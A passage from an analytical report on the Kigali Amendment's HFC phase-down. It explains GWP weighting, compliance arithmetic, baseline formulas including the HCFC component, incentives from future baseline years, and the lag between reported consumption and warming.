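where p is the percentage for the year. This holds whether the party uses one tonne of HFCs or a million. It holds at 90 per cent and at 15 per cent, and it would have held even if the parties had agreed on a complete phase-out. Adding past HCFC use to the baseline would not have helped, because HCFCs have positive ODPs and would have raised the right-hand side while the left-hand side stayed at zero.

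So HFCs needed weights above zero, and those weights had to be based on a measure of warming to reflect the harm in question. Stricter percentages or a different baseline would not have fixed the problem. It had not arisen before because HFCs were the first class of chemicals in the treaty that do not themselves deplete ozone, as the Ozone Secretariat points out in a 2026 briefing on the amendment's tenth anniversary.

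### The compliance test

With GWPs as the weights, a party complies in a given year if

Σ mᵢ × Gᵢ ≤ p × B

where mᵢ is the number of tonnes of gas i that the party consumed that year, Gᵢ is the GWP in the annex, and B is the party's baseline in tonnes CO2e. The sign Σ means that the party adds up the products for all the gases. The baseline is itself a sum of the same kind,

B = Σ bᵢ × Gᵢ

where bᵢ is the number of tonnes of gas i that count towards the baseline, including the share of past HCFC use.

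Now suppose that scientists revise their estimates and every GWP goes up by the same factor, k. The party's consumption becomes k times as large, but so does its baseline, and the test becomes

k × Σ mᵢ × Gᵢ ≤ p × k × Σ bᵢ × Gᵢ

The k cancels, which leaves the original test. If every GWP rose by 14 per cent, a party consuming 900,000 tonnes CO2e under a cap of 1,000,000 would have consumption of 1,026,000 and a cap of 1,140,000. It would still be at 90 per cent of its cap and would be allowed to use the same tonnage of gas as before.

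Only the ratios between the weights affect compliance. The parties could divide every GWP by 1,430 and count in tonnes of "HFC-134a equivalent", and no country's obligations would change. Using CO2 as the reference gas makes it easier to compare a cut in HFCs with a cut in coal use, but the cap would work equally well without it. Very small weights would limit HFCs as firmly as large ones, as long as none was zero.

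The result depends on using the same GWPs for consumption and the baseline, which Article 3 ensures by taking both sets from the same annexes. If the parties raised every GWP by 14 per cent but kept the old baseline totals, each country would have to cut its tonnage by about 12 per cent to stay within its cap.

The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* record that in 1995 the parties lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Methyl bromide is the only gas in its annex, and each party's limit is a percentage of its own past use of the gas. The new ODP therefore reduced each party's counted use and its limit by a seventh, so the amount of methyl bromide it was allowed to use stayed the same.

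The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, the 2020 law that phases down HFCs in the United States, lists the same weights as the treaty under the name "exchange values". That name is more exact, because the weights set the rate at which a company can exchange one HFC for another under the cap.

### Swapping one HFC for another

The 18 HFCs share a single cap, so a party may replace any one with another at the rate set by their GWPs. UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, calls this the "basket approach".

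R-410A, the blend that took over from HCFC-22 in many air conditioners, shows how large the effect can be. The annexes list only single compounds, so a party works out the GWP of a blend as the average of its ingredients, weighted by mass. R-410A is half HFC-32, with a GWP of 675, and half HFC-125, with a GWP of 3,500:

0.5 × 675 + 0.5 × 3,500 = 2,087.5, or about 2,088

A thousand tonnes of R-410A therefore use up 2,087,500 tonnes CO2e of a party's allowance. If the party uses pure HFC-32 instead, the same allowance covers

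2,087,500 / 675 ≈ 3,093 tonnes

Because the amendment counts HFCs in CO2-equivalent tonnes, a country that switches from R-410A, an equal blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125 by weight, to pure HFC-32 can use three times as much gas within the same cap. Each tonne of HFC-125 it gives up frees enough of the cap for more than five tonnes of HFC-32.

A cut in CO2e can be much larger than the cut in the amount of gas. Take an industrialised country whose baseline consists of 1,000 tonnes of R-410A and nothing else. If it switches entirely to HFC-32, the 60 per cent limit that applies from 2024 lets it use about 1,856 tonnes. The 30 per cent limit from 2029 allows 928 tonnes, still enough to replace almost all of its R-410A tonne for tonne. Only the last two steps bring the limit well below the original tonnage, to about 619 tonnes in 2034 and 464 tonnes in 2036. By then the country needs equipment that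 uses less refrigerant, or gases outside Annex F, which don't count towards the limit. These include HFO-1234yf, used in car air conditioners, and propane, to which UNEP gives GWPs of 4 and 3.

The drafters wanted parties to choose gases such as HFC-32, which warm the climate less per tonne, so this is not a loophole. UNEP credits the cap with rewarding low-GWP gases and equipment that leaks less, prescribing no technology, and leaving room for a high-GWP gas where no affordable substitute exists. A ban on particular gases would have required the parties to agree on each use separately.

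A government can pass the same incentive on to companies. The EU's 2014 regulation on fluorinated gases does this by giving producers and importers quotas in CO2e, according to *Selecting and Using GWP values for Refrigerants* (2021) by EFCTC, a trade association of European fluorocarbon producers. An importer with a fixed quota can sell far more cooling gas if its customers accept gases with a low GWP.

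The exchange works only among HFCs, because HCFCs have their own cap in ODP tonnes. A country that gives up HCFC-22 sooner than it must cannot use more HFCs in return. The exchange also depends on accurate GWPs. If the GWP assigned to one HFC is too low relative to the others, parties have a reason to use too much of it, and the cap will allow more warming than intended even if every party observes it.

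### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change the treaty by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment alters numbers already in the treaty and binds every party those numbers apply to, without ratification. An amendment changes the treaty's structure or scope and binds only the countries that ratify it.

Article 2(9) lists the numbers the parties may adjust without a new amendment. Before 2016, these were the ozone-depletion potentials and the size and timing of the cuts. At Kigali, delegates added the global warming potentials of the CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, so the parties can later update those in the same way.

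An adjustment has to draw on the treaty's regular scientific and technical assessments, and the parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting. They are supposed to reach consensus. If they cannot, the adjustment needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 (developing) countries voting and a majority of the non-Article 5 (industrialised) countries voting. Either group can therefore block a change on its own, although industrialised countries make up only about a quarter of the membership. An adopted adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties, even for countries that voted against it.

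The parties can make large changes by adjustment, as they did in 2007 when they sped up the HCFC phase-out. Adjustments can also change baselines. At the 1995 meeting where the parties changed the weight of methyl bromide, they also reduced the share of past CFC use in industrialised countries' HCFC baselines from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent.

The list of gases and the unit are harder to change. To add an HFC to Annex F, or to weight HFCs by something other than GWP, the parties need an amendment. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) shows that delegates adopted the Kigali text under Article 9(4) of the Vienna Convention, which also allows a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The vote only adopts the wording, which countries must then ratify. Since 2019, the Kigali Amendment has taken effect for each newly ratifying country 90 days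 after it deposits its ratification. The country must also have ratified the previous amendment, agreed in Beijing in 1999, before or at the same time. The only quicker route is for a government to declare that it will apply the HFC limits provisionally while its ratification is pending.

ODPs are still the treaty's only weights for the 22 parties that had not ratified the amendment by November 2026, so an adjustment to the GWPs would not affect those parties. According to allAfrica, they include the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Equatorial Guinea.

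The procedure for changing the time period behind the GWPs is less clear. The 100-year period, which has long been disputed, appears only in the column headings of the annexes. Articles 2(9) and 3 refer to "global warming potentials" without specifying a period. A government that wanted 20-year values could argue that putting them in the column is an adjustment, and its opponents could reply that this would replace the unit rather than update it. The second reading seems more natural, but the parties have not settled the matter.

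### Gases without a weight

A footnote to the HCFC table in Annex C gives any gas listed without a GWP "the default value 0" until the parties supply one by adjustment. If an HFC had a value of 0, the original problem would return, because a party could use any amount of the gas without adding to its calculated level. This cannot happen at present, since all 18 HFCs in Annex F have a GWP.

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*, 32 of the 40 rows for HCFCs have no GWP. Most of these gases have little or no commercial use. Where a country did use one, the default GWP of zero makes its HFC limit stricter, because HCFCs enter the HFC rules only through the baseline, and the country gets no allowance there for its past use of that gas.

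Delegates accidentally left some gaps in this table. HCFC-123 has two rows, one for a whole family of isomers (molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements) and one for the isomer that companies mostly sell. Its GWP of 77 appears only in the family's row, and HCFC-124 likewise has a GWP only for the family. HCFC-141 and HCFC-142 have GWPs only for their main commercial isomers, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b. On a literal reading, if a country had reported its use under a row without a GWP, that use would have added nothing to its baseline.

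The parties dealt with this in 2018 in *Decision XXX/10*, which instructs the Ozone Secretariat to use the existing value for both rows in each case when it calculates baselines. For a developing country with 100 tonnes of HCFC-141 in its HCFC baseline, the decision adds 47,125 tonnes CO2e to its HFC baseline (100 tonnes × 725 × the 65 per cent that counts), enough for about 33 tonnes of HFC-134a. The footnote provides for blanks to be filled by adjustment, but the parties used an ordinary decision. For HCFC-123 and HCFC-124, they justified this by their original intent. They seem willing to skip the adjustment procedure when a correction is obvious and nobody objects.

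Unlike a listed gas with a zero, a gas missing from Annex F is not subject to the HFC licensing and reporting rules, and the parties cannot bring it under the cap by adjustment. The 2022 annex by Burkholder and colleagues covers 162 HFCs, nine times the treaty's 18. Those 18 include the ones that dominate the market, so the gap matters little for now, but a company could in principle develop a new HFC with a high GWP and sell it outside the cap until another amendment took effect. American law is more flexible because it allows the Environmental Protection Agency to add an HFC by regulation if its exchange value is above 53, the lowest value in the original list.

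Even the UN's own staff can get wrong which gases are on the list. *Global Warming Potential (GWP) of Refrigerants*, a fact sheet from OzonAction, the UNEP branch that helps developing countries comply, includes HFC-161 in its table of the treaty's values, but the gas is not in the text that delegates adopted. The mistake makes almost no difference to any total because HFC-161 has a GWP of only 12.

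### Weights from 2007

The treaty's GWPs come from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. By the time delegates adopted them in 2016, the IPCC had published a newer set in its next report. EFCTC notes that lawmakers typically use the newest GWPs available when they write a regulation. Delegates probably preferred the older set because governments were using it in their national greenhouse gas inventories and the EU had used it in its 2014 regulation.

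Countries now use the later set of values when they report emissions under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. As a result, a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes CO2e under the Montreal Protocol and 1,300 under the Paris Agreement. Nobody can compare totals from the two treaties without converting them.

The IPCC published new GWPs again in 2021. The table compares the treaty's GWPs with the 2021 figures in *Refrigerants*, a fact sheet on refrigerants in commercial use.

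| Gas | GWP in the treaty (2007 values) | 2021 value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | 1,430 | 1,530 | +7% |
| HFC-125 | 3,500 | 3,740 | +7% |
| HFC-32 | 675 | 771 | +14% |
| HFC-143a | 4,470 | 5,810 | +30% |

Part of the recent increase in GWPs cancels out in the compliance test. Every GWP is a ratio to the warming from CO2, so when scientists lower their estimate for CO2, the GWPs of all other gases rise by the same proportion. EFCTC's *Refrigerant GWP Values* attributes most of the increase to such a revision, which by itself raised GWPs by about 14 per cent compared with those based on the previous CO2 value.

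The differences between the rows do not cancel out. A tonne of HFC-143a counts as much as 3.1 tonnes of HFC-134a on the treaty's figures and 3.8 tonnes on the 2021 figures. Suppose two countries have the same baseline of 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a and 200 tonnes of HFC-143a, leaving out HCFCs for simplicity, and both must meet the 60 per cent limit. Country A stops using HFC-143a and consumes 975 tonnes of HFC-134a. Country B still consumes 200 tonnes of HFC-143a and cuts its HFC-134a to 349 tonnes.

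| Tonnes CO2e | With the treaty's GWPs | With the 2021 GWPs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for both countries | 1,394,400 | 1,615,200 |
| Country A | 1,394,250 | 1,491,750 |
| Country B | 1,393,070 | 1,695,970 |

Using the treaty's GWPs, both countries are just below their caps. Using the newer ones, country A is nearly 8 per cent below its cap and country B is 5 per cent above it. The two countries count as equal under the treaty's GWPs, although according to current science country B's gases would cause about 14 per cent more warming.

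Real countries use a wider mix of gases, which reduces the effect. EFCTC's *IPCC AR6 Updated GWP Values for HFCs and HFOs* (2021) recalculated the EU's total supply of HFCs with the 2021 values. The total in CO2e was 11 to 13 per cent higher for each year from 2007 to 2017, a period that includes the baseline years of the EU's phase-down, and 9 per cent higher for 2018 and 2019. The later increase was smaller mainly because companies had by then cut their supply of HFC-143a especially fast. EFCTC concluded that new GWPs would have "very limited, if any overall effect" on the phase-down, because the baseline would rise as well.

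EFCTC's members sell these gases and have an interest in stable rules, but its figures support the conclusion. If the baseline rises by 11 to 13 per cent and current supply by 9 per cent, supply falls by roughly 2 to 4 per cent relative to the cap, so the update would have made the EU's limit slightly easier to meet. An earlier EFCTC calculation used a different set of new GWPs and produced larger increases, of 17 to 19 per cent in the baseline and 14 to 15 per cent in supply, but supply again fell by about 2 to 4 per cent relative to the cap. This is expected, because a factor common to the baseline and supply cancels out.

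The parties do not appear to have adjusted any GWP since 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's website still lists the original values. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that a working group of the parties discussed the fund's budget, halon in aircraft, inhalers and destruction technology in July 2026. The Secretariat's summary of the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali does not mention a change to the GWPs either.

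There are reasonable arguments for leaving the GWP values unchanged. The estimates rise and fall: OzonAction's fact sheet lists HFC-134a at 1,300 in 1995, 1,430 in 2007, 1,370 in 2010 and 1,300 again in 2014, and the 2021 value is 1,530. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which for HCFC-22 was 1,790 plus or minus 630 in 2011. A country that plans its phase-down over 20 years would gain little from following each revision, and its customs officers and importers would have to keep learning new figures. EFCTC also cites the ODPs as a precedent, wrongly stating that the parties have never changed them. The parties changed the value for methyl bromide once, though this had no practical effect.

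ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, objected in 2021 that policies based on GWPs do not always keep up with the science. For most HFCs, this objection has little force against the Kigali cap, because their GWPs have risen by fairly similar amounts. It is stronger for HFC-143a, whose GWP has risen by 30 per cent, well outside the general trend, so the treaty now undercounts the climate impact of countries that rely on it. R-404A, the blend common in supermarket refrigeration, is about half HFC-143a. Adjusting the treaty's GWP for HFC-143a would correct most of the distortion.

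The complaint is also stronger where a law sets a fixed GWP threshold because the threshold, unlike a baseline, does not rise when GWPs are revised upward. Under its 2014 regulation, the EU banned new small split air conditioners from 2025 if their refrigerant had a GWP of 750 or more. HFC-32, the usual replacement for R-410A in these machines, has a GWP of 675 under the values the regulation used and 771 under the 2021 values. If the EU had switched to the 2021 values without moving the threshold, it would have banned the gas that manufacturers had adopted to comply. EFCTC responds that lawmakers chose the thresholds to fit the available refrigerants, so a new estimate of a gas's GWP is no reason to reclassify it.

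## How the new baselines were built

Every Kigali limit is a percentage of a baseline, but in 2016 no country had a suitable one. The existing baselines were in ODP tonnes and covered only ozone-depleting gases, so converting them to CO2e would still have left out all HFC use. Delegates therefore had to choose baseline years for HFC use and decide what to do about countries that still relied heavily on HCFCs.

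Those countries reasonably worried that an HFC limit equal to their current HFC use would leave no room to replace HCFCs. Suppose half of a country's air conditioners still ran on HCFC-22 in the baseline years. The ozone rules required the country to give up nearly all of that gas by 2030, and for many machines the affordable replacement was an HFC, so its HFC use would probably have to grow. Delegates therefore added part of each country's HCFC baseline to its HFC baseline. OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* describes this HCFC component as an allowance for the portion of HCFCs that HFCs may replace.

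### The formula for each group

A party's baseline, in tonnes CO2e, is

B = H + s × C

where H is its average yearly HFC consumption over three set years, C is its HCFC baseline converted with the GWPs in the annexes, and s is the share of C that it may add. The amendment text published by the Ozone Secretariat has different years, shares and cuts for four groups of parties.

| Parties | Years for H | Share s | Cuts from baseline, with the year each starts |
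|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 10% (2019), 40% (2024), 70% (2029), 80% (2034), 85% (2036) |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 5% (2020), 35% (2025), 70% (2029), 80% (2034), 85% (2036) |
| Article 5 Group 1 (most developing countries) | 2020–2022 | 65% | freeze (2024), 10% (2029), 30% (2035), 50% (2040), 80% (2045) |
| Article 5 Group 2 (India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf states) | 2024–2026 | 65% | freeze (2028), 10% (2032), 20% (2037), 30% (2042), 85% (2047) |

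For developing countries, the HCFC baseline, C, is their average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010. For industrialised countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Avoided CO2e*, it is their HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 2.8 per cent of their CFC consumption in that year. The parties presumably added the CFCs to leave room for a replacement gas, which is also why delegates later added HCFCs at Kigali. The separate baseline for production uses the same years and shares.

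Delegates almost certainly gave GWPs to the five CFCs because of the 2.8 per cent, although the amendment does not state a reason. They gave none to halons, carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform, which are not used to calculate any HCFC baseline. If they had wanted a general record of how much the old gases warm the climate, they would probably have included these too.

The CFC share matters despite its small size because CFCs have very high GWPs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) gives American CFC consumption in 1986 as about 306,000 ODP tonnes. If consumption was similar in 1989, 2.8 per cent of it is roughly 8,600 ODP tonnes, more than half of the American HCFC baseline of 15,248. Fifteen per cent of that amount, converted to CO2e, adds roughly 6 to 14 million tonnes to an HFC baseline of 303 million, depending on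 the mix of CFCs.

### A worked example

Take a Group 1 country that used an average of 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year in 2020 to 2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. Then

H = 1,000 × 1,430 = 1.43 million tonnes CO2e

C = 1,000 × 1,810 = 1.81 million tonnes CO2e

B = 1.43 + 0.65 × 1.81 = 2.61 million tonnes CO2e

The next table converts each limit back to tonnes of HFC-134a. The last column shows how much the country could use if its baseline had no HCFC component.

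| From | Limit (million tonnes CO2e) | HFC-134a allowed (tonnes) | Allowed without the HCFC component (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.61 | 1,823 | 1,000 |
| 2029 | 2.35 | 1,640 | 900 |
| 2035 | 1.82 | 1,276 | 700 |
| 2040 | 1.30 | 911 | 500 |
| 2045 | 0.52 | 365 | 200 |

If the country keeps using 1,000 tonnes a year, it will not have to cut until 2040, sixteen years after the freeze begins. Without the HCFC component, it would have to start cutting in 2029.

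Whether the HCFC component is too generous depends on what happens to the HCFC-22. If the country was still using the full 650 tonnes that the ozone rules allowed it in 2020, and then replaces it tonne for tonne with HFC-134a, its HFC use rises to 1,650 tonnes, just above the 2029 limit. If it uses the blend R-410A instead, its HFC use reaches 2.79 million tonnes CO2e, which is above even the 2024 limit. On those assumptions, the component is about the right size or slightly too small. But a country that had already replaced its HCFC-22 with HFCs by 2020 has those HFCs in its 2020–2022 average, so adding the HCFC component counts the same demand for cooling twice.

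If a country's HFC use stays at its baseline-year average, the cap first binds when the required cut exceeds the HCFC component's share of the baseline. In the example that share is 45 per cent, so the cap first binds in 2040, when the cut reaches 50 per cent. A country with a share of 8 per cent has to act in 2029, and one with a share of 60 per cent can wait until 2045.

### Unused headroom

In 2021 the Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* criticised what it called the "HCFC adder". The initiative, a programme of the German development agency GIZ, traced the 65 per cent to the HCFC phase-out, which required developing countries to cut HCFCs to 65 per cent of their 2009–2010 level by 2020. Negotiators assumed that countries would be at about that level. Many had cut much faster, some to zero, with money from the Multilateral Fund. They still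 add the full 65 per cent, so the countries that cut HCFCs the most have the most inflated HFC baselines.

The initiative was mainly concerned about how the baselines would be used under the Paris Agreement. If a government treats its Kigali baseline as a forecast of its HFC use, it can promise to stay below the forecast, change nothing, and report a reduction. It might also sell carbon credits for that reduction. The initiative therefore suggested that developing countries voluntarily limit the HCFC component of their baselines to what a realistic forecast would support.

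Later data support the complaint, although the size of the error is uncertain. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, calculates that developing countries used on average 41 per cent of their HCFC baselines in 2020 to 2022 (EIA, 2025). But only the 2020 figure, 49 per cent, covers all 147 countries. The 2021 and 2022 figures must exclude China, since the countries they cover have a combined HCFC baseline smaller than China's alone. The Ozone Secretariat's nearly complete data for 2024 show developing countries using 36 per cent of their baselines, when the rules still allowed 65 per cent.

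Replacing 65 per cent with the actual figure would make only a modest difference. With 49 per cent, the baseline in the worked example falls from 2.61 to 2.32 million tonnes CO2e, but a country with flat HFC use still would not have to cut until 2040. The same is true with 41 per cent. Most of the headroom comes from the assumption that HFCs will replace HCFCs on a large scale. A country can avoid that replacement by going straight to hydrocarbons or other gases outside the cap.

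The HCFC component also affects the plans the Multilateral Fund pays for. EIA (2026) found that 69 of the 84 national plans approved by then allow the country to use more HFCs in 2029 than it averaged from 2020 to 2022. The table draws on both of EIA's briefings.

| Country | HCFC component as share of baseline | HFC use in 2024, compared with 2020–2022 average | Planned 2029 limit, compared with 2020–2022 average |
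|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 60% | +152% | +114% |
| Mongolia | 49% | +89% | +75% |
| South Africa | 37% | +16% | +36% |
| Brazil | 27% | −18% | +23% |
| Thailand | 27% | −24% | +10% |
| Tanzania | 17% | −21% | +8% |
| Uganda | 8% | −2% | −2% |

The last column closely follows the HCFC share, as the formula implies, but actual use follows it much less closely. Brazil, Thailand and Tanzania have room to increase their HFC use but are using less than before. Botswana has used almost all of its room, with reported use in 2024 just 143 tonnes CO2e below its limit, the equivalent of 100 kilograms of HFC-134a. Mongolia was just under its limit in 2024 and 19 per cent over it in 2025.

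Group 1 countries' HFC use in 2024 was about 38 per cent below their combined baseline. China used 572 million tonnes CO2e against a baseline of 905 million. The HCFC component explains only part of such gaps. In Brazil, the gap is 29 million tonnes. The HCFC component accounts for 19 million of that, and a fall in use since the baseline years accounts for the other 10 million.

In a document that EIA quotes, the Fund's own secretariat noted that few plans had a final target below the country's latest reported HFC use. Measured against that use, almost all the plans would show a "climate disbenefit". The secretariat objected that this comparison would ignore the growth the plans prevented. That is a fair point, but the size of the prevented growth depends on the forecast. EIA wants the Fund to base forecasts on each country's actual HCFC use in the baseline years, because with the full 65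 per cent the Fund could take credit for preventing growth that would never have happened.

Some baselines are also wrong because of bad data. Belize reported 73,601 tonnes CO2e for 2020, 1,137,903 for 2021 and 121,648 for 2022. It has asked to correct the 2021 figure to about 112,000, which would cut its baseline by two-thirds. Syria's use in 2025 was 95 per cent below its baseline, and Côte d'Ivoire's in 2024 was 87 per cent below, drops large enough to cast doubt on the baseline figures. Mali's baseline, by contrast, may be too low. Mali used 1.57 million tonnes in 2025 against a limit of 0.40 million, and it has asked to raise its HFC figures for 2020 to 2022 more than tenfold. Under the treaty's formula, that would raise its baseline to about 1.49 million tonnes, still slightly below its 2025 use. Mali may well have missed most of its imports at first, since few poor countries had good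 HFC records in 2020. But a government that is over its limit also has an interest in finding higher figures for the baseline years. CEEW, an Indian think tank, lists scant HFC data and "inflated baselines" among the threats to the amendment.

### The case for the HCFC component

Supporters can reply that the headroom protects countries that are only starting to buy refrigerators and air conditioners. Use per person differs greatly between countries. Ethiopia's baseline is under 3 kilograms CO2e per person, and the country has not come close to using it. After its last cut in 2036, the United States will still be allowed about 132 kilograms per person, based on its 2024 population. If Ethiopia used all of its headroom, hardly anyone could call the result excessive. EIA itself accepts that the schedule was right to allow for some growth in developing countries.

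The component is poorly suited to helping late developers, though. Its size depends on how much HCFC a country used in 2009 and 2010, so it is largest for countries that already had a lot of cooling equipment. Uganda's baseline is under 1 kilogram per person. Because it used almost no HCFCs, its component is only 8 per cent of the baseline, and it has to cut its HFC use slightly by 2029. South Korea, which kept its developing-country status under the Protocol, used more than 1,000 kilograms per person in 2024 and adds the same 65 per cent as everyone else.

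The other defence is that the HCFC component helped to secure a deal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, records that the Kigali negotiations "went to the brink and back". Developing countries were accepting earlier baseline years than some of them wanted, and they asked for concessions in return. According to Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down*, they asked industrialised countries to make a 70 per cent cut by 2027 and to have no HCFC component in their own baselines. Industrialised countries kept a component of 15 per cent and got until 2029 to make the cut. It is hard to imagine them keeping that component while refusing one to countries that were much earlier in the HCFC phase-out. This supports having a component for developing countries, but a figure lower than 65 per cent might also have been acceptable.

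The chosen formula gave many countries more room than they needed, but its HCFC component did not reward anyone for polluting more, a technical advantage that critics tend to overlook. The HCFC figures for 2009 and 2010 were already fixed by 2016, so no government could increase its allowance by using more HCFCs. Tying the component to actual HCFC use in 2020 to 2022, as the criticism might suggest, would have given countries a reason to slow their HCFC phase-out.

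### Baseline years in the future

The HFC part of the formula lacks this protection. The baseline years of industrialised countries had already passed when delegates met, but those of developing countries were four to ten years away. A developing country that used more HFCs in its baseline years would get a higher limit for decades.

The size of the reward follows from the schedule. One extra tonne CO2e in a single baseline year raises the three-year average, and so the baseline, by a third of a tonne. A Group 2 country may then use 100 per cent of its baseline for four years, 90 per cent for five, 80 per cent for five and 70 per cent for five, which adds up to 16 baselines' worth of consumption between 2028 and 2046. The extra tonne therefore buys

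(1/3) × 16 ≈ 5.3 tonnes

of additional allowance over those years, and a little more in each year after. For Group 1 the figure is about 5.5 tonnes between 2024 and 2044. Because the treaty counts gas when a country makes or imports it, nobody even has to use the extra tonne. An importer can put it in a warehouse and sell it later.

Countries will not necessarily buy extra gas to raise their baselines. The gas costs money, and the buyers are private companies, not the ministries that would benefit from a higher limit. Companies have their own reason to buy extra only if they expect a shortage, or expect the government to allocate future quotas according to past imports. A higher baseline also doesn't help a country that would have stayed below the lower one anyway.

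During the Kigali talks, the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and advocacy group, tried to show that the later baseline years would do little harm. Its paper *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/ 2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016) compared three options, using projections by the treaty's technical panel. All three included the 65 per cent HCFC component and the same sequence of cuts, which started four years later under the later baseline.

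| Option | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|
| All developing countries use 2020–2022 | 64 |
| All developing countries use 2024–2026 | 51 |
| China uses 2020–2022, the rest use 2024–2026 | 59 |

The centre concluded that once China had accepted the earlier baseline years, letting everyone else use the later ones would reduce the benefit by only 5 billion tonnes over 35 years, or 8 per cent. It called the difference insignificant and asked industrialised countries to stop arguing about it. India wanted the later years, so the centre was defending its own government's position, but its arithmetic, though limited, is sound.

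The deal differed from the centre's third option in two ways that partly offset each other. Only ten countries took the later baseline years, which reduces the loss. But those ten got a slower schedule than the centre had assumed, with a cut of 30 per cent in 2042 instead of 70 per cent by 2041. The comparison also has a more basic limitation. It used the same projected growth for both sets of years, so it measures the loss from waiting while consumption grows but cannot show whether countries would use more because the baseline years were still to come.

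### Growth and intent

The reported data are consistent with such behaviour. Production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, and then fell. The Ozone Secretariat calls the fall a significant achievement because it came before any of these countries had a limit to meet. The figures would also have risen and fallen this way if importers had stocked up during the baseline years and then sold from their warehouses. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

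The United Arab Emirates, a Group 2 country, reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes CO2e in 2024, its first baseline year. That is second only to China among developing countries and more than twice India's 67 million. It is also close to the 172 million tonnes of the United States, which has about 32 times as many people. If all of it were R-410A, it would come to 6.6 kilograms of refrigerant per resident. Whatever the country reports for 2025 and 2026, the 2024 figure alone adds about 50 million tonnes to its baseline, which allows it nearly 800 million tonnes of consumption between 2028 and 2046.

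EIA calls this "extraordinary growth", reasoning that the country had only the eighth-highest HCFC baseline among developing countries, so its HFC use must have grown faster than that of others. This is suggestive, but annual HFC figures would be much better evidence. Climate Change Tracker's *United Arab Emirates' Greenhouse Gas Emissions in CO₂ Equivalent* offers some independent support. It estimates that fluorinated gases, which include HFCs, were the country's fastest-growing greenhouse gases over the ten years to 2025, when they reached about 30 million tonnes. However, emissions lag behind consumption by years, so this estimate cannot confirm a jump in imports in 2024.

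Even solid evidence of growth would be weak evidence of intent. The Emirates have a hot climate and are a major trading centre. If traders re-exported gas without recording it, the country's consumption would look too high. Gas that factories put into air conditioners for export also counts as the country's own consumption, because the treaty does not count gas inside finished products as an export. A reporting error is also possible, as in Belize. The country accepted the amendment only in April 2024 and reported its licensing system for HFC trade in August 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so its first year of data may be poor.

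Other Group 2 countries do not show a common pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, both baseline years, reported HFC use fell by 17 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 20 per cent in Oman but rose by 27 per cent in Pakistan. If governments across the group were deliberately building up their baselines, use would probably have risen in more countries. Better evidence of intent would be large stocks of unsold gas, official encouragement to import early, or a sudden drop in imports in 2027 while equipment sales held steady. The Secretariat can calculate the Group 2 baselines only after parties report their figures for 2026, the last of the three baseline years, which are due by the end of September 2027.

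## How well the new unit has tracked warming from HFCs

The Kigali limits count HFCs when countries make or trade them, but the gas warms the climate only after it leaks. Reported consumption can therefore fall long before emissions do, and the warming may not ease until long after emissions fall.

### From purchase to warming

Suppose a country has bought 100 tonnes of HFC-134a a year for decades. Its equipment holds about 1,000 tonnes, and a tenth of that leaks each year, so emissions are also 100 tonnes. The country then cuts its purchases to 40 tonnes. Leaks depend on the gas already in the equipment, so they decline only as that stock runs down. After t years they are

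emissions = 40 + 60 × 0.9^t tonnes

The amount in the air falls even more slowly, because HFC-134a has an atmospheric lifetime of 13.5 years. The table shows each quantity as a percentage of its level before the cut, assuming the amount in the air was steady until then.

| Years after the cut | Purchases | Emissions | Amount in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 75 | 96 |
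| 10 | 40 | 61 | 87 |
| 20 | 40 | 47 | 69 |

After ten years, purchases are down 60 per cent but the heating from the gas is down only 13 per cent. Real delays are longer because HFC use was growing before the limits began, so the amounts in equipment and in the air can keep rising for some time after sales fall. Temperature lags further behind because the oceans warm slowly.

Consumption in CO2e is still a reasonable measure of eventual harm, since it estimates the warming that the year's gas will cause if all of it escapes. The estimate is too high if technicians recover and destroy the gas, so the handling of old equipment matters. IGSD expects 61 billion tonnes CO2e of fluorinated gases to enter the market and end up in products. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Multilateral Fund has so far given 127 developing countries a total of $12 million to list their stocks of used and unwanted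 gas and plan for its disposal. The sum is small relative to the stock, and it does not cover destroying the gas.

### What countries have reported

The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Developing countries' consumption had peaked a year earlier, so reported consumption in industrialised countries must have risen in 2023. Importers there may have stocked up before the limit for most of these countries dropped from 90 to 60 per cent of baseline in 2024. If they did, part of the 2024 fall came from buying gas a year early, and data for 2025 and 2026 will be a better guide to the trend.

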